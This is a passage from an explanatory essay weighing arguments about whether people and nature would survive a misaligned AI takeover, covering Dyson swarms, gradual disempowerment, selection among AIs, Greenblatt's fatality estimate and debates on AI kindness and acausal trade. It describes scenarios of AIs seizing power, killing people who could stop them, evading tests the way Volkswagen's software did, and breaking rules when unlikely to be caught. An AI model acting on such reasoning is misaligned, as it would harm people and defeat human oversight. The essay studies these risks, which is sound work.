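The Earth absorbs about 1 × 10²² joules of sunlight a day, so the energy stored in the whole biosphere equals two days of that sunlight. Soares's figure is too high for the planet as a whole but nearly right for land, where most biomass is. An average square metre of land holds seven or eight days' worth, and a square metre of rainforest holds considerably more.

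The value of the biosphere as fuel depends on how big the AI's industry has become. Burning all of it would supply humanity's present energy use for about 33 years, so a young AI with an economy of today's size might find it valuable. But the Sun emits the same amount of energy in about fifty millionths of a second. Soares argued that an AI could use both, and would burn the biosphere if it got back more energy than it spent on the harvest. Paul Christiano replied that this energy would be negligible beside the gain from industrialising quickly without regard for the climate. The arithmetic supports Christiano. A solar panel on average land would produce more electricity in about two weeks than a power station could get by burning everything that had grown there, though the AI might still clear forests to make room for panels.

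Machines could also use the Earth itself as building material. Nearly 12 million tonnes of rock and metal lie beneath each square metre of its surface. To take the planet apart, they would have to lift all of it against its own gravity, which takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The sunlight reaching the Earth would take some 45 million years to deliver that much energy, but the Sun's full output would deliver it in about a week. Machines confined to the Earth could strip its surface, but they would need to build a vast energy supply in space before they could dismantle the planet.

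### Enclosing the Sun

If industry moved into space, it would release its waste heat away from the Earth, and Abbot and Malani say the waste-heat limit would then be moot. But if industry kept growing there, it would eventually use so much of the Sun's light that little reached the Earth.

In 1960 Freeman Dyson described how a civilisation might capture a star's whole output. A rigid shell around the Sun would be unstable, so Nachtrieb and Smith describe a swarm of separate collectors, each in its own orbit, that beam power by laser or microwave to wherever it is needed. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 20 trillion times what people use, so energy use would have to double only 44 times to match it. At one doubling a year, industry would need the Sun's whole output 34 years after reaching the level that would warm Earth by 10 K. At 2.3 per cent growth a year, the same increase would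 take about a thousand years.

Without sunlight, the Earth would have almost no source of warmth. Its interior supplies less than a tenth of a watt per square metre, which by the Stefan–Boltzmann law would keep the surface at only about 35 K, cold enough to freeze the air. Land would freeze within weeks and the sea surface within a few years. Microbes in deep rock and around hot springs on the sea floor would probably last longest, since the ocean would take many thousands of years to freeze to the bottom.

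An unfinished swarm could do this. In the simple model, about 17 per cent less sunlight would cool the surface to 275 K, the lower end of the stable temperate climates in *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets*. The next colder stable state is a planet with open water only in a belt. Spreading ice would reflect more light, so a smaller loss of sunlight might be enough.

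The Earth might not freeze if machines captured the Sun's light, because they would have to release the energy as heat after using it. If a swarm inside the Earth's orbit radiated this heat in all directions, the Earth would still receive about as much energy as it does now, but in the infrared. It would freeze if the machines stored the energy, spent it on work such as launching spacecraft, or pointed their radiators elsewhere. Plants and plankton would die whether or not the Earth froze, because they cannot photosynthesise with that kind of infrared, and nearly all animals depend on them for food. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) concludes, more cautiously, that a Dyson sphere would make the survival of other life on Earth "much less probable".

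The caution makes sense, because the machines could leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. They would be giving up the two-billionth of the Sun's light that Yudkowsky compares with Arnault's $77, or they could use even less energy by lighting the Earth artificially. Whether the Earth went dark would therefore depend on the machines' goals, although geometry and thermodynamics determine what would happen to it if it did.

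### Whether nature could outlast people

Overheating, too, depends on both physics and the machines' goals. Any industry that released 900 times today's heat on the Earth's surface would overheat it. But the machines would have to want ten more doublings and keep building on Earth when they could build in space. Computers also work better when cool, and the scientist James Lovelock thought machines would keep the Earth cool for their own sake. They might still be careless if they were in a hurry. Christiano thinks haste is most likely during a conflict between powerful AI systems, when growing a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share of everything.

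Some people already have an ambition to expand without obvious limit. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, report that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres and gave progress towards using the Sun's entire output as a main reason. This is weak evidence about what an AI would want, and SpaceX has no plan to block Earth's sunlight.

An article on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance that nature would survive an AI that kills all humans at below 0.1 per cent. Many people assume that nature would recover, as it probably would after a nuclear war. The article argued that this comparison fails because a war would leave sunlight and soil free for whatever survived, whereas the AI would remain and compete for both.

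Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on long-term risks, disagreed in the comments. He argued that many people value conservation and that it might be a fairly simple goal to give an AI, so some version of it could survive in a system that was otherwise misaligned. Such an AI could expect to own far more than one planet, so it might preserve the Earth. But an AI with this much regard for living things would probably spare some people too. Cotton-Barratt mostly accepted this objection, but he suggested that an AI might be just strong enough to take power if it was willing to kill everyone, and too weak to do it reliably otherwise. It would then have a reason to kill people, because they could stop it, but no similar reason to destroy forests.

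When the author asked for his odds, Cotton-Barratt said about 1 per cent, and added that he was not confident the author's figure was too low. Both numbers are guesses, and both seem low, because they should include the chance of an AI that kills people for its own safety and then wants very little, as well as one that likes forests. The argument that companies would replace an unambitious AI with a more ambitious one would not apply after such a killing, because no companies would be left. Nature would also outlast people for a while in almost any scenario, since an AI that inherited today's industry would need time to complete its ten doublings, whether a decade or several centuries.

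Cotton-Barratt gave nature a much better chance of surviving, in the tens of percentage points, if an AI killed most people but not all. In most of the futures he imagined where nature survived, the AI also kept a small number of humans alive.

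## The view that competition could displace people without a revolt

In the scenarios so far, an AI takes power and then people die. Several writers think AI could also displace people without seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improved steadily and every system did more or less what its owner asked. Companies, governments and ordinary customers would hand work to machines that did it better or for less money, and anyone who refused would lose ground to others who used the machines.

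### Industries that no longer need people

Almost every industry today has some stake in human survival, because it employs people or sells to them. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks AI could remove that stake through a process he calls industrial dehumanization. Machines would take over one industry after another, until the automated industries could supply each other with everything they needed. In a 2023 paper with Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch described two pressures that push companies toward this. A company operates faster if it automates its own work, and it closes deals faster if it trades with other automated companies. Once these companies no longer needed people as workers or customers, they would have no commercial reason to keep them alive. Critch expects that people would then die from pollution, resource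 depletion, armed conflict or all three.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a 50 per cent chance of extinction by this route and a 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable systems and die as a result. He added these personal estimates to get an 85 per cent chance that everyone is dead by 2050.

People would die this way only if those who still held power let it happen. Critch thinks they would, because he expects a significant and increasingly powerful share of humanity to be "okay with that". This is his weakest premise. In the discussion below the post, one reader objected that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power, and that a gradual process would give them years to use very capable AI to work out where things were heading. Another reader doubted that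 the slow process would be what killed people, since the technology it requires would also give somebody a faster way to kill everyone. Critch agreed about any extinction that is complete within a decade, but not about one that takes until 2050.

His remedy is to strengthen industries that look after people, starting with health care, so that powerful businesses have a financial interest in keeping people alive. A third reader replied that machines can multiply so quickly that anything specific to humans would soon be tiny by comparison and easy to ignore.

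### Who, if anyone, intends it

Critch later placed this route among several others in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). The paper sorts events in which AI kills all or nearly all people by whether anyone intends to kill and, if so, who.

- Nobody: people die from the side effects of a machine economy.
- States: automated defences answer one another's border violations until a world war kills almost everyone.
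- Institutions: robotics companies that can defend and supply themselves go to war with governments.
- Individuals: small groups who want everyone dead use AI to plan and carry out attacks.
- The AI itself: systems that already run the economy stop needing people and consume them along with the rest of the biosphere.

An event that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on the list. If attackers mean to kill only some people and almost everyone dies, Critch and Tsimerman count the deaths as intentional. The categories are defined to cover every possible case, so the taxonomy isn't evidence that any category is likely. It also leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, in which nobody kills anyone.

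In the first category's scenario of industrial dehumanization, humanoid robots become common from 2027, people befriend them, and more and more countries grant them legal rights. From 2030 robots earn wages, and they soon make up most of the world's workers, customers and voters. Farmland becomes worth more for solar panels than for crops. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and most of them starve within a few years of the end of farming.

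The dates look much too early, but the argument does not depend on them. The scenario requires a series of political decisions, in which people give robots property and the vote and then fail to protect their own food supply while they still can. Some of the killing is intentional, since robots kill violent protesters "as pests". Starvation kills far more people, which is presumably why Critch and Tsimerman still call the outcome unintentional.

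### Two firms and a habitat

A small example with invented numbers shows how competition could squeeze out anyone who pays to keep the Earth livable. Two firms, Green and Grey, each start with $100 million, earn 10 per cent a year and reinvest what they earn. Grey spends nothing on its surroundings. Green spends $3 million in the first year to keep the air, water and soil around its factories fit for people, so it grows by only 7 per cent. If Green gives up three points of growth every year, its share of their combined wealth after *t* years is

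1 / (1 + (1.10 / 1.07)ᵗ)

The share falls from a half to a third in 25 years and to 6 per cent in a century. By then Green is nearly 870 times as rich as when it started.

This calculation assumes that the habitat's cost rises in step with Green's own wealth. Other assumptions give very different results.

| What the habitat costs Green | Share after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
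| $3 million every year | 42% | 41% | 41% |
| 3% of Green's own wealth | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| 1.5% of both firms' combined wealth | 30% | under 1% | bankrupt |

If the cost stays at $3 million, it soon becomes trivial and Green permanently keeps about 41 per cent of the wealth. But Grey might want the same land and water for its factories. The price would then rise with the wealth of the whole economy, and Green would run out of money in the fifty-first year.

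Kulveit and colleagues distinguish these last two kinds of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but hold a shrinking share of the economy, as Green does when it gives up three points of growth a year. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is richer than ever, because machines have bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials.

Faster growth would shorten the process. Suppose Grey doubled in size every year and Green still grew at 70 per cent of Grey's rate. Green's share would fall to 1 per cent in 28 years, compared with 166 years at the original rates.

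### How institutions could stop serving people

Critch's argument is mainly about industry. Kulveit and colleagues extend it to culture and the state, and they give two reasons why these institutions have served people fairly well so far. First, people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Second, the institutions cannot run without people, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed its members.

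In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Farmers grow coffee because people can buy it with their wages. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces. They might get little warning, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines can do every task.

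Governments would change for similar reasons. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and a ruler who relies on human soldiers has to worry that they might refuse an order. An automated state would need neither citizens' taxes nor human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which rely largely on oil money and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens.

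Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how destructive ideologies can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and spread most ideas. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

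In their account, the process ends in permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. They say only that it "could plausibly lead to human extinction" through absolute disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still among the most democratic countries in the world. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that people should secure their protections before machines replace them. Kulveit and colleagues could also answer that pensioners have working children,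 and that no oil state has ever been able to replace its police and civil service.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, because chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and investors might hesitate to build them while most of the world's customers were losing their incomes.

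### Natural selection among machines

Whether people could live with such an economy would depend partly on what its machines were like. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would tend to produce selfish AIs. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions under which natural selection operates on anything, alive or not. The members of a population must differ, new members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, since companies use many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

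Hendrycks adds that selection may come to shape AI more than its designers' intentions do, and that selection usually favours selfish behaviour. He calls a system selfish if it acts in ways that spread systems like itself at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's AI can do everything the first one can, and can also break the law for profit when it is unlikely to be caught, so it will probably win more business over time.

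Evolution has also produced a good deal of kindness, but Hendrycks thinks the usual reasons for it would not cover people. Animals return favours, which makes sense for a machine only while people have something to offer it. Animals also help their relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for such help spreads when

*rB* > *C*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the one who gets help, and *C* is the cost to the helper. Between a machine and a person, *r* is practically zero. Machines might be much more closely related to each other, so this kind of selection would lead them to favour their own.

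Lewontin's conditions establish that there will be some selection, but not how strong it will be. Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the general mathematical form of the argument, and it also helps to show where the argument is weakest:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* measures how selfish each system is, *w* is how many successors it has, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive if more selfish systems have more successors. The last term reflects how successors differ from their predecessors, and it is negative if developers make each new version less selfish than the one before. Average selfishness rises only if their sum is positive, which the three conditions do not guarantee. The covariance could also be negative, if customers and regulators got rid of systems that cheat. People bred dogs to be far friendlier than wolves in much the same way. Butler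 assumed in 1863 that machines would evolve by being useful.

Hendrycks answers that people can select only for what they can see, much as MIRI argues about testing. Volkswagen once fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions during official tests, and an AI could do something similar. He also expects AI generations to shrink, perhaps to minutes, which would leave people little time to inspect each one. These are good reasons to doubt that breeding alone would keep AI friendly, but they do not show that the pressure towards selfishness would outweigh it. Hendrycks concedes that the strength of that pressure is an open question.

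He expects people to become "a displaced, second-class species", losing influence rather than going extinct. But he adds that AIs might outcompete people and "be what survives".

### What machines would do to their surroundings

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has developed and defended Landry's ideas, reach a far more extreme conclusion by applying selection to the machines' physical parts. Their theory, substrate-needs convergence, has roughly four premises.

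1. AI eventually becomes self-sufficient, as a population of chips, software, robots and factories that repair and replace one another without human help.
2. Parts that happen to have effects which get them maintained and multiplied become more common, whatever goals the software has.
3. Those parts need conditions that living things cannot tolerate. Chip-making, for example, involves extremely high temperatures.
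4. No control system could detect and reverse all such effects indefinitely.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, argues that the machines would make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life over the long term. The theory's proponents hold that nobody could build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with living things, even in principle, so the only safe course is never to build one. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, predicts the end of all carbon-based life, including humans. Unlike instrumental convergence, the theory does not require any machine to make plans.

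The fourth premise is the weakest, because a claim that something is impossible in principle needs something close to a proof. Selection requires variation, and engineers can make accidental variation extremely rare. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of its software and follows the majority. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error between checks, the chance that at least two fail together is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce the risk further. But the system could still change through what it learned, and Landry and Ellen's argument is about machinery that learns.

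A reader commenting on *the convergent dynamic we missed*, another piece on the theory, raised a different objection, that deliberate engineering already works much faster than selection. The reply was that comprehensiveness matters as well as speed, because selection acts on every effect a part has, including those no engineer thought to check.

Defenders of the theory also say that virtually the whole machine population would have to show restraint, because any exception would keep growing. That would be true if nothing stopped the exceptions. Animals face the same problem, since any cell that multiplies without restraint could take over the body, but the immune system destroys many such cells first. It sometimes fails, and the animal dies of cancer, but most animals live long enough to reproduce. Safety mechanisms might similarly last a very long time without lasting forever. The theory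 gives no clear way to tell whether displacing people would take fifty years or a million.

### Whether people could hold competition back

The main reply to all these arguments is that they assume competition continues more or less unchecked, when people often restrain it. Hendrycks himself says that unprecedented coordination could prevent natural selection from taking hold. He notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years under strict regulation, and that international cooperation has kept several countries from building nuclear weapons. People could also own the machines and live on the profits, or governments could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. In the example of the two firms, a law could make Grey look after its surroundings too, or take Green's land off the market so that its price no longer rose with the machine economy.

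Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these protections would last. On ownership, they cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. People might eventually be too weak to defend their property rights. Redistributing AI profits to everyone would make citizens completely dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

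Institutions can corrupt one another, which weakens the usual answer that they keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. Competition between countries also makes regulation harder, because a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies, too, have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them. Kulveit and colleagues still recommend taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

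There is a good case that the protections could fail, but not that they must. The aristocrats are a better precedent for lost influence than for extinction, since they lost political dominance over several generations, but most kept their lives and much of their land. Machines would also give up relatively little by protecting a habitat once they could build in space. The most dangerous period would be before that, when machines and people competed for the same land.

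During that period people would need other ways to get the machines' work done, which Sienicki and Sienicki call "replacement options". These might disappear early. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think machines will take, before the machines can do them, so a government that later wanted its human officials back might find nobody qualified.

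## The view that a takeover would leave many people alive

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt both regard AI takeover as a serious danger, but neither thinks it would almost certainly kill everyone. Christiano wrote in 2023 that a takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gave a more detailed estimate in its 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance that nobody survives at about 25 per cent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

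Greenblatt and Christiano accept much of the argument for extinction. Greenblatt agrees that if AIs held effectively all power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he and Christiano think there is a good chance that the AIs would have at least a very weak reason to keep people alive. The survivors would still be permanently disempowered, so the dispute is only about whether people would also die out.

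Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. His definition of death includes an AI rewiring someone's brain without consent until they are effectively a different person. It also includes uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, unless the person would accept this after thinking it over.

### What sparing people would cost

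Yudkowsky measured the AI's loss from sparing people by the sunlight it would give up. Christiano and Greenblatt think the AI would lose more through delay, because it would have to build more slowly or more carefully to avoid wrecking the human habitat. If it planned to settle other galaxies, some of them would move out of reach while it waited, since the universe is expanding. But the universe expands on a timescale of roughly ten billion years, so the AI would lose only a few ten-billionths of everything it could otherwise reach for each year of delay.

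Greenblatt imagines an AI that builds at full speed until it can make shelters for everyone, pauses while it moves people into them, and then carries on. He expects the delay to last less than a year and probably less than a month. Christiano also guesses that it would be closer to a month than a year. He adds that the delay would be hours or days if AI developed as fast as MIRI expects.

People in shelters would survive, but most other living things might not. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a trace of concern for people could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere around them. To keep the Earth livable, the AI would have to do more of its building in space. He thinks this would delay it by less than three years, probably less than one, and mean giving up about a billionth of its eventual resources. The AI would need some motive to accept even this small loss.

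Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that when so few resources are at stake, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

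In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, you buy only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of your fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI could easily prefer the galaxy to keeping humans alive.

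The objection can be put in symbols. Let *R* be everything the AI could eventually own and *c* the fraction it would lose by sparing people. If the AI thinks human survival is worth a fixed amount *v*, it spares people only when

*v* > *cR*

If it is instead willing to give up a fraction *w* of whatever it owns, it spares them when

*w* > *c*

The size of the universe cancels out of the second condition but not the first. For example, one commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. This AI would value eight billion lives as much as eight million stars. It would give up the solar system to save them, but it would kill everyone to gain a thousandth of a galaxy. With billions of galaxies within reach, even a month's delay would lose it more stars than that.

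Greenblatt replied that he means the second kind of concern, which people often show. He said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy. His critic thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to share this trait, because a mind that ignored the size of the stakes would be worse at many other tasks. Greenblatt did not think this was so obvious. Neither had direct evidence, but we can see from the objection that an AI wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. It would also need to judge what it gives up for them as a share of its wealth, or have something like a rule against killing them.

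### Preferences left by training

Christiano argues that an AI could easily develop some concern of this kind even if nobody managed to build it in. In his main exchange with Soares, which took place in 2023 under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano used "kindness" to mean giving some resources to help weaker creatures get what they want. He estimated that humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to this. Yudkowsky and Soares, as he understood them, were about 90 per cent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Humans are the only example anyone has of a highly intelligent mind, so he found it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind.

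He also argued that such a small amount of kindness takes almost no resources, so neither evolution nor training would put much pressure on a mind to lose it. He added that if an AI ends up with a complicated mix of preferences, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect, there are many chances for one of them to be kind.

Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human niceness depends on many details, and that a very different mind would fill them in differently and end up with something people would not recognise as nice. Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to understand one another. Christiano says Yudkowsky gives aliens perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being kind and AIs practically none.

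Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten separate accidents each made people a bit kinder, other minds probably had different accidents that did the same, and the effects should tend to average out. Kindness would look much rarer if it had a single freak cause. AIs also learn to imitate people who are known to be kind, and developers reward them for appearing kind. The argument from many accidents seems stronger for aliens, who would also have evolved among relatives and rivals, than for AIs, whose main link to human history is the text they learn from. Christiano concedes that evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to do without it, while developers keep training AIs as they become cleverer. Enough training on tasks where kindness is a handicap would eventually remove it.

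Current chatbots are weak evidence for or against the idea that AI would care about people. A reader asked Soares why language models that seem to care about people did not count against his view. He answered that predicting what a caring person would write is not much evidence of caring. That is reasonable, but predicting such text is not evidence of indifference either.

Soares's broader reply is that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on itself, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". If developers knew how to give an AI a small, stable concern for people's real interests, they could presumably give it a large one. This argument is convincing when developers are trying to instil concern deliberately, but Christiano and Greenblatt are mostly relying on the AI acquiring it by luck. An AI with a million stray preferences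 might have one that favours people, and that would not help developers make this preference the AI's main goal.

### Whether the survivors would still be us

Soares also doubts that a stray preference like this would preserve people as they are. He calls Christiano's kind of kindness "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. He objects that there are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences, and most of them would not be good for it. He asks whether an AI that set out to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He also doubts that people are kind in the sense Christiano's argument requires. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship.

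Christiano answered that most people trying to help creatures would try something else if they saw that the creatures hated it. He said people could avoid doing something the creatures thought was as bad as murder without a perfect theory of what the creatures wanted. Soares said he was more worried about cases where the creatures agreed to every step but ended up with an outcome they would never have chosen at the start.

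After the exchange, he said he now found it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would preserve existing people but warp them, rather than kill them. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024), which reprints most of the debate, also records that he was unsure whether he would put more than 90 per cent on his claim that people would end up dead. That is still far from Christiano's 50 per cent, partly because the two differ on what counts as death.

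Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a different problem. He expects that a very powerful mind would stop understanding kindness as people ordinarily do once it thought the idea through. An AI might conclude that it has no reason to favour the people who happen to exist over all the minds it could create, or it might prefer some idealised version of a human. Habryka thinks he might well reach the first conclusion himself. Christiano doubted that people who reflected for a long time would abandon 99 per cent of their kindness to those who already exist.

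Another reader argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own development away from results it found horrifying. Habryka replied that the AI might be content with a result that horrified people. He had seen people reason their way to moral theories by steps that seemed fine to them but appalled him. His objection is hard to answer confidently because nobody has seen a superintelligent mind reflect on its values. It also applies to AIs that developers have aligned on purpose, so it is not a problem only for Christiano's view.

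An AI that cares a little about people might still treat them badly. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting the weak would not have another trillionth devoted to enjoying power over them, and thought he might prefer being killed to living under such an AI. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily have preferences about people that conflict with their own. He was disputing only the claim that it would kill them out of indifference.

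### Trade with distant strangers

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if somebody else paid it to. For example, if it expected to meet aliens one day and thought some of them might value humans, it could keep people, or recordings of their brains, to trade. Yudkowsky himself sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

Greenblatt also relies on acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who never meet or communicate. Each keeps its side of a bargain because it predicts that the other will too. Suppose people on a distant planet have built a superintelligence that shares their values, and they suspect that AIs elsewhere have overthrown their makers. They could make some paperclips on behalf of any AI that wants paperclips and spares its makers. An AI on Earth that wanted paperclips and predicted this would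 have a reason to spare humans. The trading partner might also be humans in another branch of quantum history, if such branches exist.

A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, doesn't require a bargain. If many agents in the universe reason as you do, your decision to cooperate is evidence that they will too, and you would all gain. Soares said this had looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it closely.

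The trade could also take place through simulations. A civilisation that kept control of its AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and then reward the ones that spare their makers. An AI that really had taken over could not be sure it was not one of these. It would have a reason to spare people whenever

*p* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the chance it gives to being in such a simulation, *r* is the reward as a fraction of what it would otherwise own, and *c* is the cost of sparing people. If *c* is a billionth, then a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth a thousandth of everything is just enough to break even. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a reply to Soares, traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. It also appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, under the name "anthropic capture".

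Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book, that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to people who could not punish it. Distant trading partners could not punish it either, but they could refuse to trade with it if they predicted that it would cheat. Its reason to spare people therefore depends on how well those partners can predict its behavior. If they would trade as readily with an AI that killed its makers as with one that spared them, the AI would have no reason to spare anyone.

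There may also be few beings able or willing to trade for human survival. Humans elsewhere have something to offer only if some of them solved alignment. If very few did, they may have little to offer and better uses for it. Habryka found trade a stronger argument than kindness but noticed this circularity. Greenblatt answers that a tiny fraction of powerful beings would be enough if each contributed a little, and that some aliens may be better at alignment than people are.

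The buyers might not want people to go on living normal lives. One commenter compared this to Pascal's wager with several gods who all want different things. Some buyers might prefer a frozen copy or a zoo, and an AI could scan everyone and store the results until it knew who was bidding. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered as bad as death. But his critic was making the slightly different point that a buyer could want a great many things, few of which match what people want for themselves.

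Trade is the most speculative part of the case for survival, but Greenblatt gives it more weight than kindness. When asked how he divided his hopes, he said perhaps 60 per cent trade and 40 per cent the AI's own preferences.

### When a trace of concern is not enough

Greenblatt describes three ways in which people could die from industrial expansion even though the AI cared about them slightly.

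The AI might be impatient. If it valued the future 1 per cent less for every year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce that value by about 1/1,200, about 800,000 times the loss from giving up a billionth of it. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI would gain less from distant galaxies and have more reason to accept a deal with people now.

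Several AIs might be racing one another for resources. Suppose two of them are equally big and each doubles in size every month (the numbers are invented). If one pauses for a month to protect people, it will be half as big as its rival from then on, and it will own a third of the universe instead of half. If both paused, neither would fall behind, so people's lives would depend on whether the AIs could agree to pause and trust each other to do so. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to win too quickly for there to be a long struggle over resources.

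The AI might also never get round to keeping people alive. People and organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion would probably do better, but he does not rule out neglect.

A trace of concern would do even less to protect people during the takeover itself. If killing people raised an AI's chance of keeping power by one percentage point, sparing them would mean giving up about 1 per cent of everything it stood to gain, which is ten million times a billionth. Christiano thinks this danger is greatest with a fairly weak AI, which might carry out threats or be unable to control people without killing them.

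Greenblatt found some reassurance in the fact that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Commenters replied that this is a poor comparison, because coup leaders want living subjects to rule and risk foreign sanctions if they massacre them. An AI with enough robots would need neither subjects nor trade. Greenblatt answered that an AI that gained power gradually might gain little by killing people at any stage, and that an attack could provoke a stronger response. He also thought that if there were many misaligned AIs in different situations, it was more likely that one of them would benefit from mass killing. The commenters seem right about coups, but Greenblatt's point about gradual takeovers does not depend on the comparison.

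### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

Greenblatt starts with deaths from industrial expansion and then adds the other causes. All his figures assume that a takeover has already happened.

1. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or from trade.
2. A slight motive would fail about 20 per cent of the time. He lowers this to 15 per cent because there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources. The chance that a motive exists and works is then 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent.
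3. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which raises the chance that people avoid mass death from expansion to about 75 per cent. In the other 25 per cent, expansion kills a large share of humanity, and in 15 of those 25 points it kills everyone.
4. An AI might actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to killing them, because training left it with strange preferences about humans. This adds an 8 per cent chance of many deaths, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction.
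5. If expansion does not kill everyone, the takeover itself kills 25 per cent of people on average and has a 5 per cent chance of killing them all.

The three routes to extinction add up to

15% + 4% + 5% = 24%

which he rounds to 25 per cent. (Strictly, the last figure applies only in the 85 per cent of cases where expansion has left survivors, so it contributes about 4 points.) In the 75 per cent of cases without extinction, he estimates that about 35 per cent of people die from all these causes together. The expected share of people who die is therefore

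0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

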